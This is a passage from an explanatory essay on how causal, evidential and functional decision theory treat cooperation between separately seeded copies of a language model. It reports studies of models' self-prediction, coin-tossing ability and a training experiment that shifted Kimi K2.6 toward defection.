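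Models can also get simpler predictions about themselves wrong. When Zeng and colleagues inserted a misleading statement into a school mathematics problem, GPT-5.5's answer changed in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten, though both models had predicted that their answers wouldn't change. Reinforcement learning improved such predictions in three families of open-weight models, but tests across models suggested that the gains didn't come from privileged access.

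An instance might try to avoid being predicted by deciding on a probability and then acting on it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested GPT-4o on this. When the model wrote down the probabilities of a fair coin, draws from the written distribution came within 0.02 of the target. When it had to toss the coin itself in 200 separate calls, the distance from the target was 0.475, which means that one side came up about 97.5% of the time. Letting it reason first reduced the distance to 0.11.

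*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found similar errors in models told to choose each of two actions half the time. Without a record of earlier choices, Gemini took one of the actions in 37% of decisions and Luna took it in 94%. When they could see the record, most models came close to 50%, but they did so by alternating. They switched actions in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, so anyone who read the record could usually predict the next choice.

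When the instructions called for unequal probabilities, the models with a record mostly chose the likelier action. Claude Haiku chose the less likely action in 5 of 960 decisions, compared with the 166 expected if it had followed the instructions exactly. Its p was close to 0 or 1 in most of these decisions, even though the prompt asked for a value in between. This supports a U-shaped prior over p, at least for tasks of this kind. However, an instance with the record may well be able to predict which extreme applies, since the likelier action is in its prompt.

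### Why Kimi's training rewarded defection

Research on how models reason about copies has mostly measured which decision theory they favour. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, and a later version is called DTBench. Some of its questions test whether a model can apply decision theories correctly. Another 130 test the model's attitudes, and an answer can agree with evidential decision theory, causal decision theory, both or neither. So far, stronger models' answers have agreed less with causal decision theory.

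The LessWrong post about Kimi K2.6, whose rule for evidential cooperation appeared earlier, used this dataset to measure the effect of training a model against its own copies. The training used 32 prompts, each describing a prisoner's dilemma with another instance of the same model. None contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "twin", but Kimi reliably recognised the game. In some, two market stalls set prices or two captains fish a lake. In others, each copy writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperation.

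At each training step, the experimenters sampled 16 responses per prompt and scored each response by its average payoff against the other 15. They then made responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Training converged after 70 steps.

With payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, we can derive the scores in a group with k cooperators.

1. A defector gets 2 from each of the k cooperators and 0 from each other defector, which adds up to 2k.
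2. A cooperator gets 1 from each of the other k − 1 cooperators and −1 from each of the 16 − k defectors, which adds up to 2k − 17.
3. The difference is 17, whatever k is. Divided by the 15 opponents, it gives defectors an average score about 1.13 higher.

| Cooperators among the 16 | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
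| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

Whenever a group of 16 responses is mixed, with some cooperating and some defecting, training makes defection more likely, even though the group's average score falls as defection spreads. If all 16 responses make the same choice, they get the same score and the prompt has no effect on training at that step. A model that always cooperated would therefore keep cooperating, but one that cooperated 99% of the time would still produce a mixed group about 15% of the time.

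All 16 responses in a group come from the same weights and prompt, so comparing them holds p fixed. The benefit of cooperating with a copy would appear only when comparing groups with different values of p, but the rule subtracts each group's average before it adjusts the weights. The rule therefore ranks the two acts as a causal agent would, or as an evidential agent would if it knew p.

If the experimenters had paired off the responses, two cooperators in a group of four might have played each other, leaving the two defectors to play each other, and cooperation would then have earned the higher score. They scored each response against all the others partly to avoid such accidents.

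Bell and colleagues had proved a related result in 2021 for value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the average reward of each action. They considered settings in which the reward depends on the agent's policy (its probability of taking each action) as well as on the action it takes. If the agent explores enough, it can converge only to policies characteristic of causal decision theory. The twin prisoner's dilemma is such a setting, because the copy's behaviour depends on p. At every p, defecting earns 1 more on average than cooperating, so the agent can't settle on cooperation. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Kimi's training, which adjusted probabilities directly instead of learning the value of each action, but that training penalised cooperation for the same reason.

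Half of the 32 prompts paid 10 instead of 2 for defecting against a cooperator. For these, always cooperating isn't even the best policy for copies to share. If T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, two copies that both cooperate with probability p can each expect

p² − p(1 − p) + Tp(1 − p) = (T − 1)p − (T − 2)p²

With T = 2 this is p, so the copies do best if they always cooperate. With T = 4, the best value of p is 0.75, as the post notes. With T = 10 it is 9/16, or about 0.56, and each copy can expect about 2.53 instead of the 1 it would get if both always cooperated. A model would have to randomise reliably to follow such a policy, and the coin-tossing results suggest it can't do that unaided. The post mentions giving it a random number generator.

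### What changed after training

In 1,000 samples, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as correct. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 moved the other way. Only 3 of the 24 were answers to questions about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. The others included answers to 7 questions about predictors, 8 about several parties and 3 abstract ones, so the change extended well beyond the game in the training prompts.

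This makes it unlikely that Kimi simply became better informed about p. An evidential agent that learned its own p would start to defect against separately seeded copies, but it would have no reason to change its answers to abstract questions about decision theory. A commenter on the post who generally prefers functional decision theory thinks such theories should probably also recommend defecting in this setting. The commenter still finds Kimi's shift unsurprising, because the argument for defection is more direct under causal decision theory.

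The wording of the question made a large difference. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered yes in 0 of 20 samples before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that game, it answered yes in 0 of 20 samples both before and after training. Its reasoning about the second question seemed to lead it to agree with most of LessWrong that cooperation is rational. Two copies may therefore have very different output probabilities if their prompts raise the same issue in different words.

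The experimenters stress that they chose a very simple environment to make the effect easy to observe. They think it very unlikely that companies will train commercial models on games this close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. More general multi-agent training might push models towards causal decision theory more weakly and less consistently, though models may get far more of it. The experimenters have no good estimate of the size of this effect, and other training might easily override it.

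### From the same weights to the same output

The post includes three of Kimi's responses to the market-stall prompt, from steps 1, 35 and 70. Kimi learns from the prompt that the other vendor is an instance with the same weights, reading the same sheet. Each vendor can hold its price, which counts as cooperating, or slash it.

At step 1, Kimi starts with the standard argument that slashing is better whatever the other vendor does. It then infers from the shared weights and sheet that both instances will write the same thing, so only the outcomes worth 1 and 0 are possible, and it holds its price. Near the end, it considers that random seeds might differ, in which case slashing "might be safer", but rejects this because the wording "strongly implies identical output", although the prompt mentions neither seeds nor greedy decoding.

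The response from step 35 also covers randomness, using the same reasoning: "we'd converge to the same probabilistic choice". This is nearly right, since copies with the same weights and prompt do have the same probability p of holding. But the conclusion in the response that both will hold does not follow. If p were 0.8, separately seeded copies would make different choices 32% of the time.

If this inference had been true for every prompt, all 16 responses to each prompt would have agreed, every response would have scored exactly its group's average, and Kimi's training wouldn't have changed the weights. The weights did change, so on at least some prompts, instances with the same weights and the same text made different choices. Some of the other prompts included a warning that the copy might not make the same choice.

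By step 70, Kimi slashes its price. It still describes the other vendor as reasoning identically, but now concludes that both will slash because slashing is the dominant strategy. It rejects the idea that its choice could influence the other vendor, because they choose simultaneously. None of the three responses estimates how often the model would hold its price, or how uncertain that estimate should be. Training changed which argument Kimi acted on, but the published reasoning shows no sign that it made Kimi examine the correlation more carefully.

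Reasoning of this kind is also poor evidence of an instance's credences. The step-1 response reads as if Kimi were certain that the outputs would match, which would justify evidential cooperation. But its measured credence in a match might be much lower, just as Qwen's confidence varied while its written report stayed the same.

### How to measure an instance's uncertainty about p

None of these studies measures how much uncertainty about p remains after an instance has used everything it can tell about itself, which an evidential agent would need to know. *Position* (2026) describes a suitable starting point for measuring a related quantity. A model states the probability that it will answer a question correctly, and researchers compare that probability with the share of correct answers in many samples. Earlier work has often found models overconfident on such questions, and reinforcement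 learning can make their calibration worse.

For the twin prisoner's dilemma, the model would estimate its probability p of cooperating on each of many prompts, and the researchers would then run it repeatedly on those prompts with fresh seeds. They should ask for the estimate in a separate context so that the question can't change p. *Don't Ask* similarly reports that asking a model to rate its state displaces the state being measured.

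Good calibration would not determine what an evidential agent should do. Suppose a model states an 80% probability that it will cooperate on each of ten prompts, and it cooperates in 80% of all the runs on them. The table gives three ways this could happen. It uses the original payoffs and assumes that the instance knows only that its prompt is one of the ten.

| Actual p on the ten prompts | r | Two runs on one prompt disagree | Runs on independently chosen prompts disagree | Evidential choice |
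|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on eight, 0 on two | 1 | 0% | 32% | Cooperate |
| 1 on five, 0.6 on five | 0.25 | 24% | 32% | Defect |
| 0.8 on all ten | 0 | 32% | 32% | Defect |

The model is perfectly calibrated in all three cases, although its own act is conclusive evidence of what its copy will do in the first case and no evidence of it in the last.

Researchers could tell these cases apart with only two runs per prompt if they had enough prompts. Runs on independently chosen prompts that received the same estimate disagree 32% of the time. By the earlier rule, the instance should cooperate here if runs on the same prompt disagree less than half as often, which is less than 16% of the time.

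Researchers could use the same method partway through an instance's reasoning. They could stop the response, ask a separate instance that has read the text so far to estimate how often fresh runs from the original prompt cooperate, and compare that estimate with actual runs. They would also need to resume the interrupted response many times to see how often it ends in cooperation. If responses with similar reasoning so far come from prompts with very different values of p, and their final answers still help to distinguish those prompts, the reasoning hasn't yet screened off the answer from the weights.

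## What causal, evidential and functional decision theory do with the shared cause

Suppose an instance has used everything it can find out about itself and is still uncertain about p, the probability that a run of its model on this prompt cooperates. Causal and evidential decision theory use nearly the same formula to turn its credences over the values of p into a choice, while functional decision theory changes what the instance takes itself to be choosing.

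### Two averages over the same causes

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write both theories as averages over the facts that an act doesn't influence. For separately seeded copies, these include the shared cause k, meaning the weights and prompt. Let p(k) be the output probability that k determines, and let Cr stand for the instance's credence. If the copy cooperates with probability p(k), cooperating is worth 2p(k) − 1 and defecting is worth 2p(k). The theories average these values over the possible causes:

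- Causal value of an act = sum over k of Cr(k) × value of the act given p(k)
- Evidential value of an act = sum over k of Cr(k | act) × value of the act given p(k)

In the example with the cooperative model (p = 0.9) and the uncooperative one (p = 0.1), this gives:

| Theory and act | Weight on the cooperative model | Weight on the uncooperative model | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, cooperating | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = 0 |
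| Causal, defecting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1 |
| Evidential, cooperating | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.8) = 0.64 |
| Evidential, defecting | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 1.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.36 |

Causal and evidential decision theory differ here only in the probabilities they assign to the other copy's choice. A causal agent uses the same probabilities whether it cooperates or defects, so defecting comes out exactly one unit ahead whatever those probabilities are. An evidential agent uses different probabilities for each act, and here the difference is large enough to put cooperating ahead.

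Screening off simplifies the evidential formula. By the laws of probability, its last factor should use the copy's probability of cooperating given both k and the act. But k screens off the act from the copy's output, so we can drop the act and write p(k). The instance's act can then matter as evidence only by changing how likely each cause is.

The causal theory relies on screening off in another way. In the early 1980s, Skyrms and Lewis formulated it roughly as a procedure in which the agent divides the possibilities according to facts outside its influence, finds the act's evidential value within each, and averages those values, weighted by its unconditional credences in the possibilities. If those facts don't screen off the copy's output from the act, the act is still evidence about that output within each possibility, and the formula no longer gives the causal answer.

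This goes wrong, for example, when the copies share a seed. Suppose an instance knows that p is 0.7 but not what the seed will lead to. If it lists only the weights and prompt, its copy still cooperates exactly when it does, so cooperating seems to be worth 1 and defecting 0, which is the evidential verdict. To get the causal verdict, the instance must also list whether the copy cooperates. Its credence that the copy cooperates is 0.7, so cooperating is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and defecting 1.4. The causal agent can read each payoff from the table, so it doesn't need to condition on the combinations of acts that now have probability zero.

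A causal agent therefore needs a list of possible causes that screens off the copy's output, but it doesn't need to know which of them is actual. In the prisoner's dilemma, it doesn't even need accurate credences in them, but it does when the best act depends on what the copy does. Suppose each copy picks one of two files to check and gets a payoff of 1 only if they pick different files. The copies run one of two possible models. The first model picks the first file with probability 0.9, and the second model picks it with probability 0.1. An instance with credence 0.7 in the first model expects its copy to pick the first file with probability 0.66, so by the causal rule it should pick the second file.

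Once it has settled on the second file, though, it has evidence that it runs on the other model. Its credence that the copy picks the first file falls to about 0.26, and the first file now looks better. The problem is unstable, like Death in Damascus. A causal agent's credences can change during deliberation, but at any given point it uses the same credences to evaluate every act.

### The case for acting on the remaining correlation

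The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues against causal decision theory with a thought experiment about deterministic twins. Someone makes an exact copy of a deterministic AI system, moves the copy far away, and gives both systems the same inputs. Each system can either send the other $1 million or keep $1,000 for itself, and each cares only about its own money. Unless something malfunctions, both will make the same choice.

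A causal agent keeps the $1,000. If it starts out 99% sure that its twin will keep, it values sending at $10,000 and keeping at $11,000. Yet it knows that if it sends, it will receive $1 million. Carlsmith objects that the agent bases its choice on amounts it has no reason to expect. He also imagines that each twin has a whiteboard. Whatever one twin writes on its board will appear on the other's, and the twins couldn't make the boards differ even for a reward of $10 million.

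A causal theorist can answer that the twin's act was settled when somebody made the copy. But so was the agent's own act, and we don't usually think this makes deliberation pointless. If the agent may treat its own act as open although earlier facts determine it, the evidentialist sees no reason to treat the twin's act as closed. A critic might add that only one of the two matching outcomes is possible, since the program will do only one thing. That's true, but the agent doesn't know which outcome that is, and it has to choose based on what it knows.

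The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Adam Elga have also used deterministic laws to raise problems for causal decision theory. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends the theory by treating laws as predictors and examining how an option's value can depend on the agent's own choice. Neither side denies that the agent's act carries evidence about facts it can't influence, but they disagree about whether the agent should use that evidence.

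The twins' acts are perfectly correlated because the twins share every input. Carlsmith's argument is weaker for copies with separate seeds. If two such copies each wrote an idle sentence on a whiteboard, the sentences would often differ. Carlsmith accepts that the strength of a correlation can depend on the incentives, and thinks the correlation under the incentives the agent actually faces is the one that matters.

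For sampled copies, an evidentialist can appeal to average results. Over many repetitions of the two-model example, instances that cooperate earn 0.64 on average and those that defect earn 0.36. A causal theorist can split the same records by model:

| Model | Average payoff of cooperators | Average payoff of defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Uncooperative | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Both models together | 0.64 | 0.36 |

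Defectors do better on each model, but cooperators do better overall because nine in ten of them run on the cooperative model, where their copies usually cooperate too. In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz makes a similar point about business-class passengers, who are richer than other passengers but didn't become rich by flying business class. Evidentialists and causal theorists both accept the table's figures. Evidentialists say an instance that doesn't know which model it runs on should go by the last row. Causal theorists reply that whichever model it runs on, it would earn more by defecting.

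### Cooperating only while ignorant

An instance that uses evidential decision theory cooperates in this example, even though it would defect if it learned either value of p. A trusted friend who knew p would therefore advise it to defect, and the instance can predict this advice without hearing it. Schwarz gives the same argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

*Egan and Agents* modifies evidential decision theory by turning this thought into a test. An agent looks for a feature that matters to the outcome, correlates with its acts, and doesn't causally depend on them, then holds that feature fixed as a hypothesis. For copies, p is such a feature, so by this test the original evidential theory misleads the instance.

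Suppose the operator now offers to tell the instance the value of p before it chooses. Whether it should accept depends on which other instances get the offer. Suppose first that only this instance gets it, and that both models would be equally likely to accept.

1. After learning p, the instance defects whichever model it runs on.
2. The copy knows nothing about the offer, so it still cooperates with probability 0.9 or 0.1.
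3. Accepting is therefore worth 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.
4. If the instance declines and cooperates, it can expect 0.64. It should pay up to 0.36 to learn p.

A causal agent would pay nothing for the information, because it would defect with or without it. The information is valuable to the evidential agent only because, once the agent has it, defecting is no longer evidence of the uncooperative model.

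Suppose both copies receive the offer and are certain to respond identically. If they accept, both defect and get 0. The p they learn describes the prompt without the offer, and reading it can change what both copies do, which would make it inaccurate. If declining leaves the original probabilities unchanged, a copy that declines and then cooperates can still expect 0.64, so it should now pay up to 0.64 to avoid learning p.

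The textbook version, which Schwarz credits to a 1982 paper by Skyrms, uses Newcomb's problem. The demon threatens to reveal what's in the opaque box unless the agent pays £100,000. If the demon's predictions are 95% reliable, an evidential agent who doesn't see the contents takes one box and expects £950,000, or £850,000 after paying. If she sees the contents, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and the demon has probably foreseen this. She would then expect only £51,000, so she pays.

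Isaacs and Levinstein find a similar case troubling but not decisive, because the agent foresees that her later self will make a choice she now regards as worse, and pays to prevent it. She would rather commit to taking one box and then look. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that an evidential agent that could rewrite its own decision procedure would adopt one that tries to benefit the agents with which its predecessor was correlated at the moment of the change. It could then learn p and still try to benefit its copy.

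Finnveden also argues that evidential agents will sometimes pay to learn about their correlations. For example, suppose the earlier instance has a credence of 0.9 that one coin chose both models and 0.1 that each model had its own coin.

- Without further information, it cooperates and expects 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.576.
- If it finds out how many coins there were, it cooperates after hearing "one" and defects after hearing "two". It expects 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.676.

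Learning whether the other player is a copy is therefore worth 0.1. An instance that follows evidential decision theory may want to learn this but still prefer not to learn p.

### Paying to make bad news less bad

Paying to stay ignorant can protect a later choice, so Isaacs and Levinstein looked for a case in which no later choice depends on the information. In their example, captors toss a fair coin and will free a prisoner called John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, John sees a coloured light, which is red with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads, and otherwise green.

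Whenever John sees a red light, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

If John doesn't pay, the light leaves him 90% sure that the coin landed tails. If he pays, he may be in the second round, looking at a light that he rigged in the first. Red is then weaker evidence of tails. To avoid a dispute about how he should treat repeated identical experiences, Isaacs and Levinstein add a second fair coin, which makes one round's light bright and the other's dim. Suppose he sees a dim red light. As a payer, his chances of seeing red are:

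| Coin | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Tails | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 |
| Heads | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 |

The dim light is equally likely to belong to either round, so his credence in tails is (0.9 + 0.99) / (0.9 + 0.99 + 0.1 + 0.19), or about 0.867. Paying lowers his expected risk of torture by about three percentage points, so under evidential decision theory he should pay. But the coin has already landed, and his captors torture payers exactly as often as non-payers. Paying only makes red lights more common and each one weaker evidence. Under both causal and functional decision theory, he should keep his dollar.

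Lewis had this in mind when he accused evidential decision theory of managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein think Newcomb's problem doesn't prove the charge, because other theories also recommend taking one box, for reasons unrelated to news. They also argue that a tickle can't help John, since what the light means depends on what he actually chooses. Their case would also work without memory loss if John had a twin who was sure to choose as he does. Copies with the same inputs and seed would meet that condition.

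The paper considers several replies. Ahmed prefers to reserve the ostrich comparison for theories that recommend changing one's beliefs directly, for example with a pill, and evidential decision theory doesn't recommend that. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this but say the theory's recommendation is foolish whatever we call it. Requiring choices to be ratifiable would probably stop John from paying, but they reject this requirement because it sometimes rules out every option. John would also have no reason to pay in the original version if evidence about where he is in time couldn't affect his credence about the coin, but this reply fails in the version with bright and dim lights.

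The case is strong evidence against the rule that an agent should always act on any correlation that remains in its credences. It is weaker evidence against cooperating with a copy, because cooperators in the two-model example earn more as a group than defectors, while payers as a group are no safer than non-payers. A causal theorist may still think the comparison between cooperators and defectors is misleading.

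### What functional decision theory sets

Functional decision theory has an agent choose the output of its computation. It aims to preserve cooperation between copies without recommending acts merely because they are evidence of good outcomes. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between two systems that compute the same function subjunctive dependence. They distinguish it from a merely statistical link, such as the one between smoking and cancer in a hypothetical case where a gene causes both.

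If copies share all their inputs, including the seed, one computation determines both outputs. Setting that computation to cooperate gives each copy a payoff of 1, and setting it to defect gives each 0, so an agent using functional decision theory cooperates, even if it already knows that p is 0.7.

If the runs have separate seeds, the verdict depends on which computation the instance thinks it is setting, its own run's act or the probability p that both runs share.

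If the computation is the sampled act, each run has a separate computation. Setting one run's output doesn't change p or the other run's seed, so the copy still cooperates with probability p, and the instance should defect. Setting the output also doesn't change which model the operator's coin selected. An evidential agent counts the correlation produced by the coin as evidence about the copy's act, but a functional agent treats it like the correlation between smoking and cancer in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both.

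If the computation is the one that produces p, the probability of cooperating, then both copies run it. Each copy's expected payoff is p, so the best value is 1 and both should cooperate. This holds even if a copy has been told that p is 0.9, because under functional decision theory an agent considers what would follow if the computation returned a different value.

This second interpretation is closer to choosing for every copy, but a single run doesn't obviously choose a probability. When defecting against a cooperator paid 10, the best shared value of p was 9/16. An instance can't carry out that policy by choosing one act, and it may reach its decision through sampled reasoning that its copy never writes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when an agent is nondeterministic, the dependence is "weakened, but not eliminated". That leaves open how strong the dependence is between two samples from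 the same network.

They also claim that a functional agent never assigns negative value to information. Both interpretations fit that claim in this example. An instance that sets its own act defects whatever it learns about p, and one that sets p cooperates whatever it learns, so neither would pay to avoid the operator's report.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* tries to avoid the question of which computations are really the same. The philosopher William MacAskill had objected that this question may have no answer, for example when one calculator prints a minus sign wherever another omits it. In the pragmatic version, the agent starts with the choice that causal decision theory recommends, then looks for a mapping it can test and use between its own decisions and another process. If q is its credence that the mapping holds, and the copy otherwise defects, cooperating is worth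 q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. This beats mutual defection when q is above 1/2.

For copies with a shared seed, the mapping is easy to establish. For separately seeded copies, a tester who looked for differences would find many if p were near 0.5, and an agent following the pragmatic theory would then probably fall back on defection. The tester would find few if p were near 0 or 1, and the agent might then cooperate. Repeated agreement alone isn't enough for cooperation, however. Under the post's account, an agent wouldn't cooperate with a predictor that merely read a gene, and a causal theorist could say that shared weights are more like a gene than like a simulation of the agent's choice.

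### Schwarz's criticism

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz calls the theory's recommendation in the twin prisoner's dilemma "insane", though he admits that he can't prove this from premises both sides accept.

Schwarz's technical objection applies directly to copies. Suppose the weights, prompt and seed lead to cooperation. To evaluate defection, a functional agent must suppose that the same computation returns "defect", which is mathematically impossible. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from such a supposition, so the agent could infer equally correctly that the other copy defects and that the other copy cooperates. If the agent instead keeps its certainty about arithmetic while supposing a false result, its credences no longer obey the laws of probability. According to Schwarz, the paper does not explain how to calculate with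 such credences.

He asks why the agent doesn't suppose something possible, such as being the kind of agent that defects. For a copy, this could mean supposing different weights. Both copies would then have those weights, so p would change for both, and the supposition could still support cooperation. But the operator chooses the weights, and different weights would make a different model. A causal theorist would deny that an instance can choose which model it is.

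Schwarz also doubts that functional agents do better overall. In one of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but thinks his father faced the same decision and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist. He values existing, so under the theory he should have children, which leaves him worse off than a causal agent would be in his place.

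He suggests that an easier way to build cooperative agents is to make them care about each other. Suppose, with the payoffs used here, that an instance values its copy's payoff as much as its own.

| | Total if the copy cooperates | Total if the copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Instance cooperates** | 2 | 1 |
| **Instance defects** | 1 | 0 |

Cooperating is now one unit better whatever the copy does. A causal agent with these values would cooperate without knowing p, the seed or whether the other player is a copy. This result depends on changing the instance's values, so it doesn't settle what a selfish instance should do.

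### Verdicts for the original payoffs

The table assumes selfish instances and payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Its last two columns separate the two interpretations of functional decision theory. There is no separate row for instances that have a file of the weights, because an instance that can't work out p from the file still belongs in one of the first two rows.

| What the instance knows | Causal | Evidential | Functional, setting the sampled act | Functional, setting p |
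|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate seeds; p is 0.9 or 0.1, equally likely | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Separate seeds; p could equally be any value from 0 to 1 | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Separate seeds; the exact value of p, strictly between 0 and 1 | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Separate seeds; p unknown, but its written reasoning screens off its answer | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
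| Shared seed; output unknown | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Shared seed; output already worked out | Defect | No verdict, because one option has no defined value | Cooperate | Cooperate |
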